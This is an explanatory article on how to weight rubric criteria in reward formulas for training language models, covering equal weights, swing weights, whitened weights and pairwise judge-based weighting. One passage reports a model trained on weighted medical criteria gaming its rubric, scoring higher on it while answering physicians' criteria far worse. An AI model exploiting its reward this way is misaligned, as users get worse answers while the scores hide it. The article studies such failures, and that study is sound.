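# Eliciting how much users care about each requirement in a request

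## Requests, requirements and weights in a reward

A request to an AI model usually contains several requirements, stated or implied, about what the response should do or avoid. Developers who train language models increasingly turn these requirements into checklists. A second model or a small program checks each response against every item, a formula combines the results into one number, called the reward, and training changes the model so that it earns more reward. Most of these formulas multiply each item's result by a weight before adding the results together. Failing an item with a large weight lowers the reward more, so the weights influence which requirements the trained model will drop when it cannot satisfy them all.

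The weights should reflect how much users care about each requirement, but developers often give every requirement the same weight or let a language model choose the weights, without consulting any users. Market researchers and decision analysts have studied how to measure such priorities since at least the 1960s, mostly with choices about things like cars and apartments, and much of what they learned applies here.

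### From a request to a reward

Suppose a woman asks an AI model to summarise a drug trial for her father, with the dose correct, the side effects listed, no jargon, and under 200 words. To score a response, a developer rewrites each of these four requirements as a criterion, a statement that a checker can mark as met or unmet:

- D: the summary gives the same dose as the trial report.
- S: the summary lists the side effects that the trial report names.
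- J: the summary uses no medical term that a lay reader would have to look up.
- L: the summary has fewer than 200 words.

The list of criteria is called a rubric. Rubrics for training are usually longer than this one; those in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) have 7 to 20 items per question. The verifier is the model or program that decides whether a response meets a criterion. A word counter can verify L. The other three criteria need a language model that compares the summary with the trial report. Its verdicts can be wrong, but the example below assumes they are right.

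Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, which in the notation used here is

R = Σ wₖ vₖ

where vₖ is the score of criterion k and wₖ is its weight. In the simplest version, which Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, adopt, each score is 1 for met or 0 for unmet, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The reward then runs from 0 (nothing met) to 1 (everything met). Some rubrics also carry penalty criteria with negative weights, for behaviour the response should avoid.

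Suppose Response A gives the right dose and lists the side effects, but it is long and full of clinical terms. Response B is short, uses plain language and lists all the side effects, but it gives the wrong dose.

| | Response A | Response B | Uniform weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, dose correct | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| S, side effects listed | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| J, no jargon | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
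| L, under 200 words | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Reward with uniform weights | 0.50 | 0.75 | | |
| Reward with unequal weights | 0.70 | 0.50 | | |

B wins by 0.75 to 0.50 with uniform weights, but A wins by 0.70 to 0.50 with the unequal weights. The verifier's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the change in weights alone reverses the result. Both responses meet S, so S adds the same amount to each score and doesn't affect the ranking. A wins whenever the weight on D exceeds the combined weight on J and L. In the first case D has 0.25 and J and L together have 0.50, while in the second D has 0.5 and J and L together have 0.3.

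Published examples follow the same pattern. Yang and colleagues describe a response that gets the capital of France wrong but outscores the correct answer because it has a heading and a friendly closing, which the rubric counts as much as the fact. In their second example, three criteria overlap so heavily that one recommendation earns credit three times. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a Valentine's Day gift suggestion as an example in which weights fitted to human preferences reverse the order that uniform weights give.

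Weights matter only when a response misses a requirement, because a response that meets every requirement gets the same top score under any set of weights. Models often miss at least one. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a set of 75 prompts with expert rubrics, the strongest model met all the criteria on only 40.4% of tasks, and five models did so on fewer than 5%.

### How training uses the reward

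Reinforcement learning uses this number to train the model. The model writes responses, the verifier's verdicts give each one a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make better-than-average responses more probable and worse-than-average ones less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a textbook account. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes the average over several responses to the same request. Gunjal and colleagues draw 16 per request. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from a response's own reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). If A and B were the whole group, uniform weights would give A a value of −1 and B a value of +1, and training would push the model towards short, readable summaries with the wrong dose. The unequal weights would give A +1 and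 B −1, and training would push the model away from such summaries.

When responses are compared within a group and all earn the same reward, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. Any single criterion that all the responses meet, or all miss, also cancels out, however large its weight. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that fixed points encode how much a criterion should count, but not how sharply its verdict separates the responses being compared.

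### Four meanings of importance

The importance of the dose does not by itself justify a large weight on D, because "important" has several meanings and a requirement can be important in one sense but not in another.

If asked what matters most, the woman may well say the dose. Her answer would express stated importance. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, uses "importance weight" for a number of this kind, based on a person's sense of how important a category is relative to the others.

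Asking her instead which failures she would accept to get the dose right makes her describe a trade-off. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a worse result on another. A weighted sum implies many such trade-offs. Under the unequal weights above, the dose has a weight of 0.5, the same as S, J and L combined. The reward therefore gives a summary that has the right dose and fails everything else the same score as response B. She might find that trade-off absurd even if she agreed with the order of the weights.

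A third approach is to infer what she cares about from her choices. If she chooses between many pairs of summaries, an analyst can estimate how far each requirement explains her choices. The estimate depends on the summaries as well as on her. If every summary has the right dose, the dose explains none of her choices, however much she cares about it. Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius (2019), in *Judgments of importance revisited*, tested how this relates to stated importance. Their subjects compared four apartment criteria two at a time, judging which was more important, and also chose between apartments that differed on those criteria. The judgments matched a criterion's impact on choice better than they matched its weight. The best-fitting measure of impact was the weight multiplied by the criterion's coefficient of variation, which measures how much the apartments differed on it. So a person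 who calls rent more important than size may partly be reporting that rents vary a lot.

Finally, a requirement can be important in the sense that failing it spoils the response. The weighting instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) give an item 3 points if failing it would seriously harm the task or cause a key error, 2 if failing it would noticeably reduce usefulness, and 1 if the harm would be mild. This definition is sensible, but adding up the points does not fully capture it, because meeting three mild items makes up for failing one critical item. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring this problem by the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. If D is the only core criterion in the drug-trial rubric, that share is 75% with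 uniform weights and still 50% with the unequal ones.

A model can learn to exploit a weighted sum of criteria during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a small model on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised its score on the kind of rubric it trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Regrouping the same training criteria so that they had to be met together recovered about a third of the lost score. A language model did the scoring, so these figures don't directly measure clinical harm.

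These meanings have long been confused. *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement* (Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring importance and found that they agreed poorly. It concluded that the methods measure different dimensions of importance, and agreement improved when it compared only methods aimed at the same dimension. A reward that adds up scores needs weights that express trade-offs. *How to support the application of multiple criteria decision analysis?* classifies a weighted average as allowing full compensation between criteria, and its example of a selection rule recommends a non-compensatory method when the weights are "importance coefficients". Statements, choices and judgments of severity can all serve as evidence about trade-offs, but none of them can be used directly as a weight.

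### A weight values a change

Trade-offs are always between changes, so the weight on D is the value of moving the dose from wrong to right while everything else stays the same. The general idea of "dose" has no weight of its own. The British government's guide for its analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, warns against deriving weights from relative importance alone. In its example, a family is choosing between cars that are about equally safe. Safety should get a low weight, even though it sounds like the most important criterion, because the safest car is only slightly safer than the least safe. Analysts call a weight on the change from worst to best a swing weight.

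Monat shows what can happen when a weight ignores how much the options differ. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and the three cars on offer cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. The analyst scores each criterion from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, so a $200 difference fills the whole price scale. The cheapest car wins with 7.0 points against 3.0 for the most expensive, although the most expensive is best on everything except price. If the analyst reduces the weight on price to about 0.18 to fit the narrow range, the most expensive car leads the cheapest by about 8.2 to 1.8.

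People do not make this correction reliably. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports experiments in which weights from direct questions about importance did not change with the range of outcomes. Weights from questions about swings or trade-offs did change, but less than they should have. Monat concludes from such results that analysts should keep people's importance weights, since people hold on to them, and change the scales instead, setting the end points at what the person considers terrible and excellent.

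A met-or-unmet criterion has the stretched scale built in. The verifier gives a 0 on L to both a 210-word summary and a 900-word one, though the woman would hardly notice the first failure and her father might never finish reading the longer summary. Similarly, a wrong dose could be a rounding error or ten times too high. Anyone who asks her how much L or D matters has to specify which failure they mean. Otherwise she will imagine one, and a different user will imagine another.

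### Checking weights against preferences

To compare sets of weights, researchers mostly use pairwise agreement, the share of response pairs in which the higher-scoring response is the one people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. If the woman prefers A to B, the unequal weights, but not the uniform ones, get that pair right.

Yang and colleagues give a tie half credit; a stricter rule would count it as an error. The stricter rule puts uniform weights at a disadvantage, regardless of whether the other weights are any good, because uniform weights produce more ties. Four met-or-unmet criteria allow 16 patterns of verdicts and so 120 pairs of different patterns. Uniform weights tie 27 of those pairs, while the unequal weights above tie only 5. Pairwise agreement depends only on which response scores higher, whereas GRPO, in groups of more than two, also uses the distances between rewards. Two sets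 of weights can therefore agree with people equally often and still train a model differently.

The unequal weights in the example were arbitrary. A weight of 0.5 for the dose is plausible, but so is 0.4, and A and B would then tie if the combined weight on J and L rose to 0.4. A developer who wants a better basis for the weights has four options. The first is to weight every criterion equally, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does by setting the reward to the fraction of criteria met. The second is to have a language model or an expert read the request and assign the weights, as Gunjal and colleagues do and as *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does with scores from 0 to 100. The third is to ask users how much each requirement matters to them. The fourth is to show people whole responses, record which ones they choose, and infer the weights from those choices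 with a statistical model, which is close to what Liang and colleagues did with the preferences of people who work in retail.

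## The case for equal weights

Equal weights require no data about users and no opinion about their priorities. Psychologists who study prediction found in the 1970s that they are hard to improve on. The psychologists were forecasting outcomes such as which applicants would do well in graduate school, but they calculated totals the way a rubric does, by multiplying each item's score by a weight and adding the results.

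### Simple sums against experts and regression

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews five comparisons of ways to predict an outcome from several measurements. The measurements correspond to a rubric's criteria, and the outcome to users' preferences. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit the outcome, usually found by regression. An improper one sets them another way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal. Before adding up the measurements, the researchers put them on a common scale and reversed signs where needed so that higher values predicted higher outcomes. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome.

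| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new data | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
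| Value of ellipses under a set formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and they beat fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow the comparison. The exception is the psychiatric diagnosis, where regression fitted 11 weights to data from 861 patients. The grades study fitted ten weights to data from 90 students. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal ones on new cases. Even random weights did well, as long as their signs were right. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to measure but bad at combining the measurements, so they should choose the measurements and then simply add them up.

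This argument is strong for rubrics. Whoever writes a criterion already knows whether meeting it should raise or lower the score, and a rubric usually belongs to a single request. By Dawes's rule, a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria would need 105 to 400 observed preferences about responses to that one request before fitted weights were worth using. Few developers will have that many. Pooling data from many requests helps, but then the weights have to apply to general kinds of requirement instead of the specific criteria in the rubric.

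Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explains why fitted weights do worse on new data. Regression fits some of the noise in its sample, and a few unusual cases can change the weights a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from the sample. Wainer credits several of these points to Einhorn and Hogarth, who compared equal weights with regression in 1975, but disagrees with them about large samples. They would give up equal weights once a large sample showed clearly that the true weights differ, whereas Wainer thinks the loss from keeping equal weights is small even then. He also quotes the statistician Bert Green, who points out that test makers have used this approach since the US Army's early intelligence tests: they score every item in the positive direction, throw out the poor ones and count.

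Later simulations were less favourable to equal weights. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, generated data with known true weights and compared equal weights with ordinary regression and with ridge regression, a variant that copes better with correlated predictors. Equal weights beat ordinary regression only when the true weights were all positive and not too far apart and the sample had fewer than about 50 observations. Newman considers these conditions very restrictive. Rubrics easily meet two of them, since a well-written criterion has a positive weight and 50 judged responses to one request would be a lot. It is much less certain that the true weights are close together.

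Statisticians have continued to argue about this, partly over which simulations resemble real data. *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions* (Dana and Dawes, 2004) reports large prediction contests on real and synthetic data. According to *Simpler Isn't Better*, a thesis that partly replicated this work, Dana and Dawes recommended simple weights in almost every situation a social scientist is likely to meet. The thesis found that the results could change considerably within a plausible range of conditions, and it recommends keeping regression except in rare cases.

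### Why the weights often matter little

A short derivation shows how much a change of weights can do. Suppose K criteria have uncorrelated scores with the same variance, s². Let R = Σ wₖvₖ be the weighted sum and U = Σ vₖ the unweighted one. Each criterion adds wₖs² to the covariance of R and U, which is therefore s²Σwₖ. The variance of R is s²Σwₖ², and the variance of U is Ks². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

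corr(R, U) = Σwₖ / √(K Σwₖ²)

The unequal weights in the drug-trial example were 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.34, so the correlation is 1/√(4 × 0.34), or 0.86. If every pair of criteria has the same correlation r, the formula becomes

corr(R, U) = √(1 + (K − 1)r) Σwₖ / √(K[(1 − r)Σwₖ² + r(Σwₖ)²])

With r = 0.5, the same weights give 0.97. Responses that do well on one criterion then tend to do well on the others, so it matters less which one the reward emphasises.

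This correlation is a natural measure for GRPO, which standardises the rewards in each group. The agreement on pairs of responses is less reassuring. If the two sums are jointly normal, they order about 83% of pairs the same way when the correlation is 0.86, and about 92% when it is 0.97.

The drug-trial rubric has 120 pairs of verdict patterns. In 65 of them, one response meets everything the other meets and more, so any positive weights give the same order. The other 55 involve a trade-off. Uniform weights tie 27 of these, agree with the unequal weights on 21, and reverse their order on 6. The unequal weights tie the last one. Six reversals in 120 is not many, but in all six, uniform weights rank a summary with the wrong dose above one with the right dose.

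Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, gives the result in a form that is easier to apply to rubrics of different lengths. Let v be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For uncorrelated criteria, the squared correlation between equally and unequally weighted scores is 1/(1 + v²), so length makes no difference. For correlated criteria, it is roughly 1/(1 + v²(1 − α)), where α measures how consistently the criteria move together and rises towards 1 as a positively correlated rubric gets longer. With v² = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.2 between criteria, the two scores correlate at 0.89 in a rubric of four criteria and at 0.96 in a rubric of twenty. If the criteria are positively correlated and vary only moderately in importance, careful weighting therefore matters less in a long rubric than in a short one.

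That changes if one criterion matters far more than the rest. Suppose one is worth half the total and the others share the other half evenly. If scores on the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation between this weighting and a uniform one is 0.87 for four criteria but only 0.44 for twenty, because each minor criterion added to a uniform rubric reduces the most important one's share of the reward, which falls to a twentieth. If the criteria have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, these figures rise to 0.93 and 0.76.

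Rozeboom also found a flaw in the best-known theorem on equal weights. Wainer had argued that equal weights lose less than k/96 of the outcome's variance on average when there are k uncorrelated predictors with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Rozeboom showed that no more than three predictors can satisfy those premises. Wainer's arithmetic also omits a factor of two, so the average loss is k/48, or about 4% for two predictors. That is still small, but the theorem doesn't cover a rubric of twenty criteria.

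### Dominant criteria and trade-offs

If the criteria are uncorrelated, and the dose has a weight of 0.85 while the other three criteria have 0.05 each, the correlation between scores under these weights and scores under equal weights falls to 0.59. Under the bell-curve approximation, the two sets of weights then rank only about 70% of pairs the same way. A rubric that counts the dose as one of four equal items is therefore of little use to a user who cares most about getting the dose right.

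Equal weights also fail when criteria trade off against each other. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepts the mathematics of the equal-weights argument but denies that it applies to most decisions. Nobody needs weights to choose an option that is best on every criterion. Once the options that are worse on every criterion are removed, each remaining option is better than another on one criterion only if it is worse on some other, so the scores are negatively correlated. McClelland's example has two criteria with a correlation of −0.93. For someone whose true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights would account for only 12.4% of the variance in their evaluations.

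Rubrics contain such conflicts too. A complete list of side effects makes the 200-word limit harder to meet. Some responses sampled from a model are bad overall, so the correlations over a whole group may not be this negative. But the bad responses are easy to rank under any weights, and the weights are needed to rank the rest.

How much a user loses with equal weights depends on the options available. McClelland describes a choice among 24 cars rated on 11 attributes, using weights set by the Automobile Club of Southern California. Equal weights led to a car that scored 59 points on the club's own scale, while the best car scored 68. Weights based only on the rank order of the attributes led to the best car. But getting the order wrong can do more harm than ignoring it. In a two-attribute example with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights yield 90% of the attainable value and reversed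 weights only about 60%. The best remaining argument for equal weights may be that, unlike a confident guess, they cannot put a minor requirement above a major one.

Both sides of the debate cite Denver's choice of a police bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers there could not agree how to weigh a bullet's power to stop an attacker against the harm it might do. Hammond and Adelman gave the considerations equal weight and combined them with experts' ratings of the bullets. Dawes considers the result a success because the bullet they found stopped attackers more reliably and was less likely to injure than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. McClelland reanalysed the choice and found that only three of the 80 bullets could come out best, whatever the weights on stopping power and injury. Equal weights selected the middle one of the three, which would have given someone whose true weight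 on stopping power was 0.7 only 65% of the attainable value. The compromise improved on the bullet in use, but it was not necessarily the bullet that any particular person would have preferred.

### Equal weights depend on how the rubric is written

A rubric gives its criteria equal weight, but one requirement can take up several criteria. Suppose the trial report lists nausea, headache and dizziness as side effects, and the author replaces S with one criterion for each. The rubric now has six criteria, each worth a sixth of the reward. The side effects requirement used to count as much as the dose and now counts three times as much. Its share of the reward has risen from 25% to 50%, although the woman who asked for the summary hasn't changed her request.

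The split may be justified, because a summary that lists two of the three side effects now earns partial credit. But it also changes the author's priorities, perhaps without the author noticing, even though every criterion still has equal weight. If responses always pass or fail the three new criteria together, and the original four requirements are uncorrelated, the correlation between the uniform reward and a reward that uses the unequal weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 falls from 0.86 to 0.69. Splitting the dose into three criteria instead (amount, frequency and duration) raises the correlation to 0.99.

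Overlap has the same effect even when nobody intended a split, as in the earlier example of a recommendation that earned credit three times. Equal weights work better when criteria are positively correlated across the whole rubric, but if the correlation is concentrated in one cluster of criteria, that cluster counts for too much.

### Discounting correlated criteria

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of equal weights but corrects for correlation between criteria. Its method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), also writes the rubric. A language model reads the request and eight sample responses and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones, on the reasoning that a criterion most responses meet does little to separate them. Filters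 then remove any criterion that overlaps heavily with another or favours a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. The cycle stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

All this splitting would distort plain equal weights, so the last step discounts criteria that move together. The verifier's scores supply a covariance matrix C, which records how much each criterion varies and how far each pair varies together. No human preferences are needed to compute it. The method then sets

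w ∝ C^(−1/2) **1**

where **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying the scores by C^(−1/2), a step called whitening, turns them into new scores that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The method adds these with equal weights, and the formula expresses the result as weights on the original criteria, hence the name whitened uniform weights.

The justification is a bound on the probability that the rubric scores the wrong response higher. For weights w, the bound gets tighter as (w·μ)²/(wᵀCw) grows, where μ lists how strongly each criterion favours the response people prefer. If μ were known, the best weights would be C⁻¹μ. Without preference data μ is unknown, and Shen and colleagues show that whitened uniform weights do best in the worst case, provided that no criterion dominates.

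Whitening removes only part of the distortion in the side effects example. If m criteria have unit variance, correlate at r with each other and are uncorrelated with the rest, each gets a weight of 1/√(1 + (m − 1)r), compared with 1 for an unrelated criterion. Three side effect criteria with a correlation of 0.9 get 0.60 each, or 1.79 together. Equal weights without whitening would give them a total of 3, and a full correction would bring the total close to 1. RRD relies on its overlap filter to delete near-duplicates before whitening.

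The formula has other side effects. C comes from the scores, so the method also discounts two criteria that agree because good responses tend to meet both. The method also raises the weight of a criterion whose score rarely varies. If the criteria are uncorrelated, one that 95% of responses meet gets 2.3 times the weight of one that half of them meet. A general criterion gets a weight of exactly zero if it correlates at 0.4 with each of four specific criteria that are uncorrelated with one another, and all five have the same variance. Slightly stronger correlations make its weight negative.

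Shen and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive splitting can produce criteria that track quirks of the sample responses. They also advise turning off the filter based on a stronger and a weaker model where people may prefer a more cautious or shorter response than the stronger model's. In their own tests, whitened weights identified the preferred response 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points more often than uniform weights, but the procedure requires many verdicts on sample responses. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes an outside reproduction that needed 273,232 verdicts to build rubrics for 1,147 examples, or about 238 per example.

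No correction for overlap can show how much users care about each criterion. If the verdicts on the dose and the word limit have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other and with all other verdicts, whitening gives the two criteria the same weight, no matter how much more the woman cares about the dose.

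## The case for weights set by an AI judge or an expert

How much a requirement matters depends on the request. A limit of 200 words is essential if the woman has to fit the summary into a box on a form, but only a preference if she plans to print it out for her father. An average over many users and requests would blur this difference, but anyone who reads the two requests can see it. A careful reader can also tell, without a survey, that a wrong dose damages a drug-trial summary more than a stray clinical term does. If a language model reads requests well enough, it can weight the criteria in every rubric without any user data, even for a request that nobody has made before. The weights depend only on the request and the rubric, so the model sets them once per request and the reward formula applies them to every response.

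### Numbers, labels and points

The simplest method is to ask a model to rate how important each requirement is. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, small models answer an instruction with varying success. A larger model then writes a checklist of the ways such answers can fail and rates the importance of each item from 0 to 100. The researchers built checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. Training favours whichever of two responses has the higher average item score, weighted by importance.

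The researchers set the weight of one item themselves. In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added a universal requirement to every checklist and fixed its importance at 100. It asks for a direct answer in a fitting tone, without off-topic material. Reading an individual request would not have produced this weight.

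Gunjal and colleagues have a model label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common error to avoid), then convert these labels by hand into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The conversion can matter as much as the label. In one of their medical rubrics, about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, the model assigned points as well as labels, giving 5 to each of the two essential criteria and −1 to a pitfall about the risks of overcorrection. Ignoring signs, that pitfall accounts for 1 of the rubric's 23 points, or about 4%. Under the fixed conversion, it accounts for 0.9 out of 5.3, or 17%.

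Gunjal and colleagues also compared two ways of using the labels. Explicit aggregation checks each criterion separately and computes the weighted sum. In implicit aggregation, a judge model sees the response and the whole labelled rubric, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. They trained a small model with each method and tested it on medical conversations and multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation did better overall. They consider fixed sums easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. A judge that rates the whole response can fail it for a wrong dose alone, whereas a weighted sum can do so only if the dose outweighs everything else. But when a judge gives a single rating, nobody can look up how much the dose counted, or correct it.

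It is less clear that the labels themselves help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them, the trained model scored 38.8% on a set of 1,000 medical conversations, compared with 37.2% with the full rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The choice of criteria therefore seems to have mattered more than their labels. When the reward is a sum over the criteria, this may be because the labels change the total little. In the researchers' medical dataset, 34% of criteria are Important, 31% Essential, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfall. For a rubric with this mix and uncorrelated criteria, Rozeboom's formula gives a correlation of about 0.94 between weighted and unweighted scores, and the two sets of scores would order about 89% of pairs the same way.

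Experts can also set the weights. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians, who gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A physician may recognize a dangerous omission that a language model might underrate. But a developer with 130,000 instructions cannot easily afford to hire physicians to weight them all.

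Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on HealthBench's own rubrics, which physicians wrote, and on rubrics that a model wrote for the same conversations. Training on the physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%. Training on the model's rubrics led to 35.9% if the model had seen a reference answer while writing them and 32.0% if it had not. The test was scored on the physicians' criteria, which might have favored training on their rubrics. Because the comparison involves both the criteria and their weights, it cannot show whose weights are better.

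### Comparing two criteria at a time

A model that weights twenty criteria at once must compare them all and express the result in numbers. Earlier research found that language models rate text inconsistently and that one rating can bias the next towards a similar value. Yang and colleagues therefore give the model an easier task in their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW). The model sees the request, the whole rubric and two highlighted criteria, and chooses the one that a response should lose more credit for failing. The instructions rank a criterion based on an explicit part of the request above one about general quality, and a specific criterion above a vague or duplicate one. If the request gives no reason to prefer either, the model should answer "neutral".

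Language models also tend to favour an option because of its position, so ICW asks about every pair twice, in both orders. It records the results in a table with one row and one column for each criterion. If criterion i wins in both orders, the entry for i against j is a fixed ratio α, such as 2, and the entry for j against i is 1/α. If the two answers disagree or neither criterion wins, both entries are 1. Suppose the model considers the dose more important than the side effects, and both more important than the word limit. With α = 2, the table and the resulting weights are:

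| | Dose | Side effects | Word limit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Side effects | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Word limit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of the table. If **A** is the table and **w** the column of weights, they solve

**Aw** = λ**w**

where λ is the largest number for which a solution exists. With three criteria, the solution can be found by hand: multiply the entries in each row, take the cube root, and scale the results so that they add up to 1. The row products here are 4, 1 and 1/4, and their cube roots are 1.59, 1 and 0.63.

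No weights could match this table exactly. If the dose counts twice as much as the side effects, and the side effects twice as much as the word limit, the dose should count four times as much as the word limit, but ICW records every win as 2. The eigenvector is a compromise between the recorded ratios, and Yang and colleagues prove that it keeps the criteria in the right order as long as the judgments don't contradict each other.

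When they do, ICW needs to notice. For K criteria, λ equals K if some set of weights fits the table exactly, and is larger otherwise. Thomas Saaty, who developed this kind of table in the 1970s, defined a consistency index

CI = (λ − K)/(K − 1)

and divided it by the average index of random tables of the same size to get a consistency ratio. In the example, λ is 3.05 and the consistency ratio is about 0.05. Now suppose the model had put the dose above the side effects, the side effects above the word limit, and the word limit above the dose. The consistency ratio would be about 0.43, and all three weights would be equal, because the judgments cancel out.

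If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the model compares every pair again, given its earlier answers and reasons. ICW keeps the new table only if it is more consistent than the old one. The experiments allowed one revision. Each round takes K(K − 1) questions for K criteria, or 380 for a rubric of twenty.

The model only orders each pair of requirements, while the developer chooses α, which can determine which response wins. In the full drug-trial rubric, for example, the model might put the dose first, the side effects and the absence of jargon tied in the middle, and the word limit last. With α = 2, the weights are 0.40, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.14, and Response A, with the correct dose, beats the short and readable Response B by 0.63 to 0.60. With the same judgments about importance but α = 1.5, B wins by 0.67 to 0.58.

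### Agreement with preference labels

Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six sets of response pairs, each pair labelled with the preferred response. Every method used the same rubrics and verdicts, so only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 set the weights for ICW and for the methods that ask for weights directly. The table gives pairwise agreement in percent. "Direct numbers" means the model assigned all the weights at once, "named levels" is the labelling method of Gunjal and colleagues, and "whitened" is the whitened uniform weights of Shen and colleagues.

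| | Uniform | Direct numbers | Named levels | Whitened | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

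Asking models directly for numerical weights gains only 0.2 percentage points over uniform weights on average and does worse on two of the six benchmarks. Named levels gain 1.5 points, which suggests that models can sort criteria into a few groups more reliably than they can assign numbers. ICW gains 2.6 points on average and has the best result on every benchmark.

But whitened weights gain 1.7 points without any information about which criteria matter, so judgments of importance, elicited in the best way tested, beat a statistical correction by about one point. ICW also had an advantage, because Yang and colleagues chose its ratio and consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, while uniform weights have nothing to tune. Tuning the ratio probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because on the four benchmarks where they varied it, every ratio they tried from 2 upwards gave a better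 average than whitened weights.

Two further tests support the design. When the model compared all the pairs in a single query, agreement on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below uniform weights. Without the revision step, agreement on the hard chat pairs fell from 81.8% to 80.4%, again just below uniform weights. The gain on the RM-Bench chat pairs also depended on the verifier. It was 2.9 points with the main verifier and 0.3 with another.

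None of these labels records what the person who made the request cared about. In JudgeBench, the preferred response is the one that is factually and logically correct. In the precise-instructions set, labels depend on whether a response follows explicit constraints. ICW gains most on this set, as expected, because its instructions favour such constraints. The ResearchQA labels come from people who compared answers to scholarly questions, and even ICW matches their labels on only 61.2% of pairs.

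Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with the different weights. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, they measured the percentage of each trained model's responses that a judge preferred to reference responses, adjusting for length.

| | Before training | Uniform | Whitened | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
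| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

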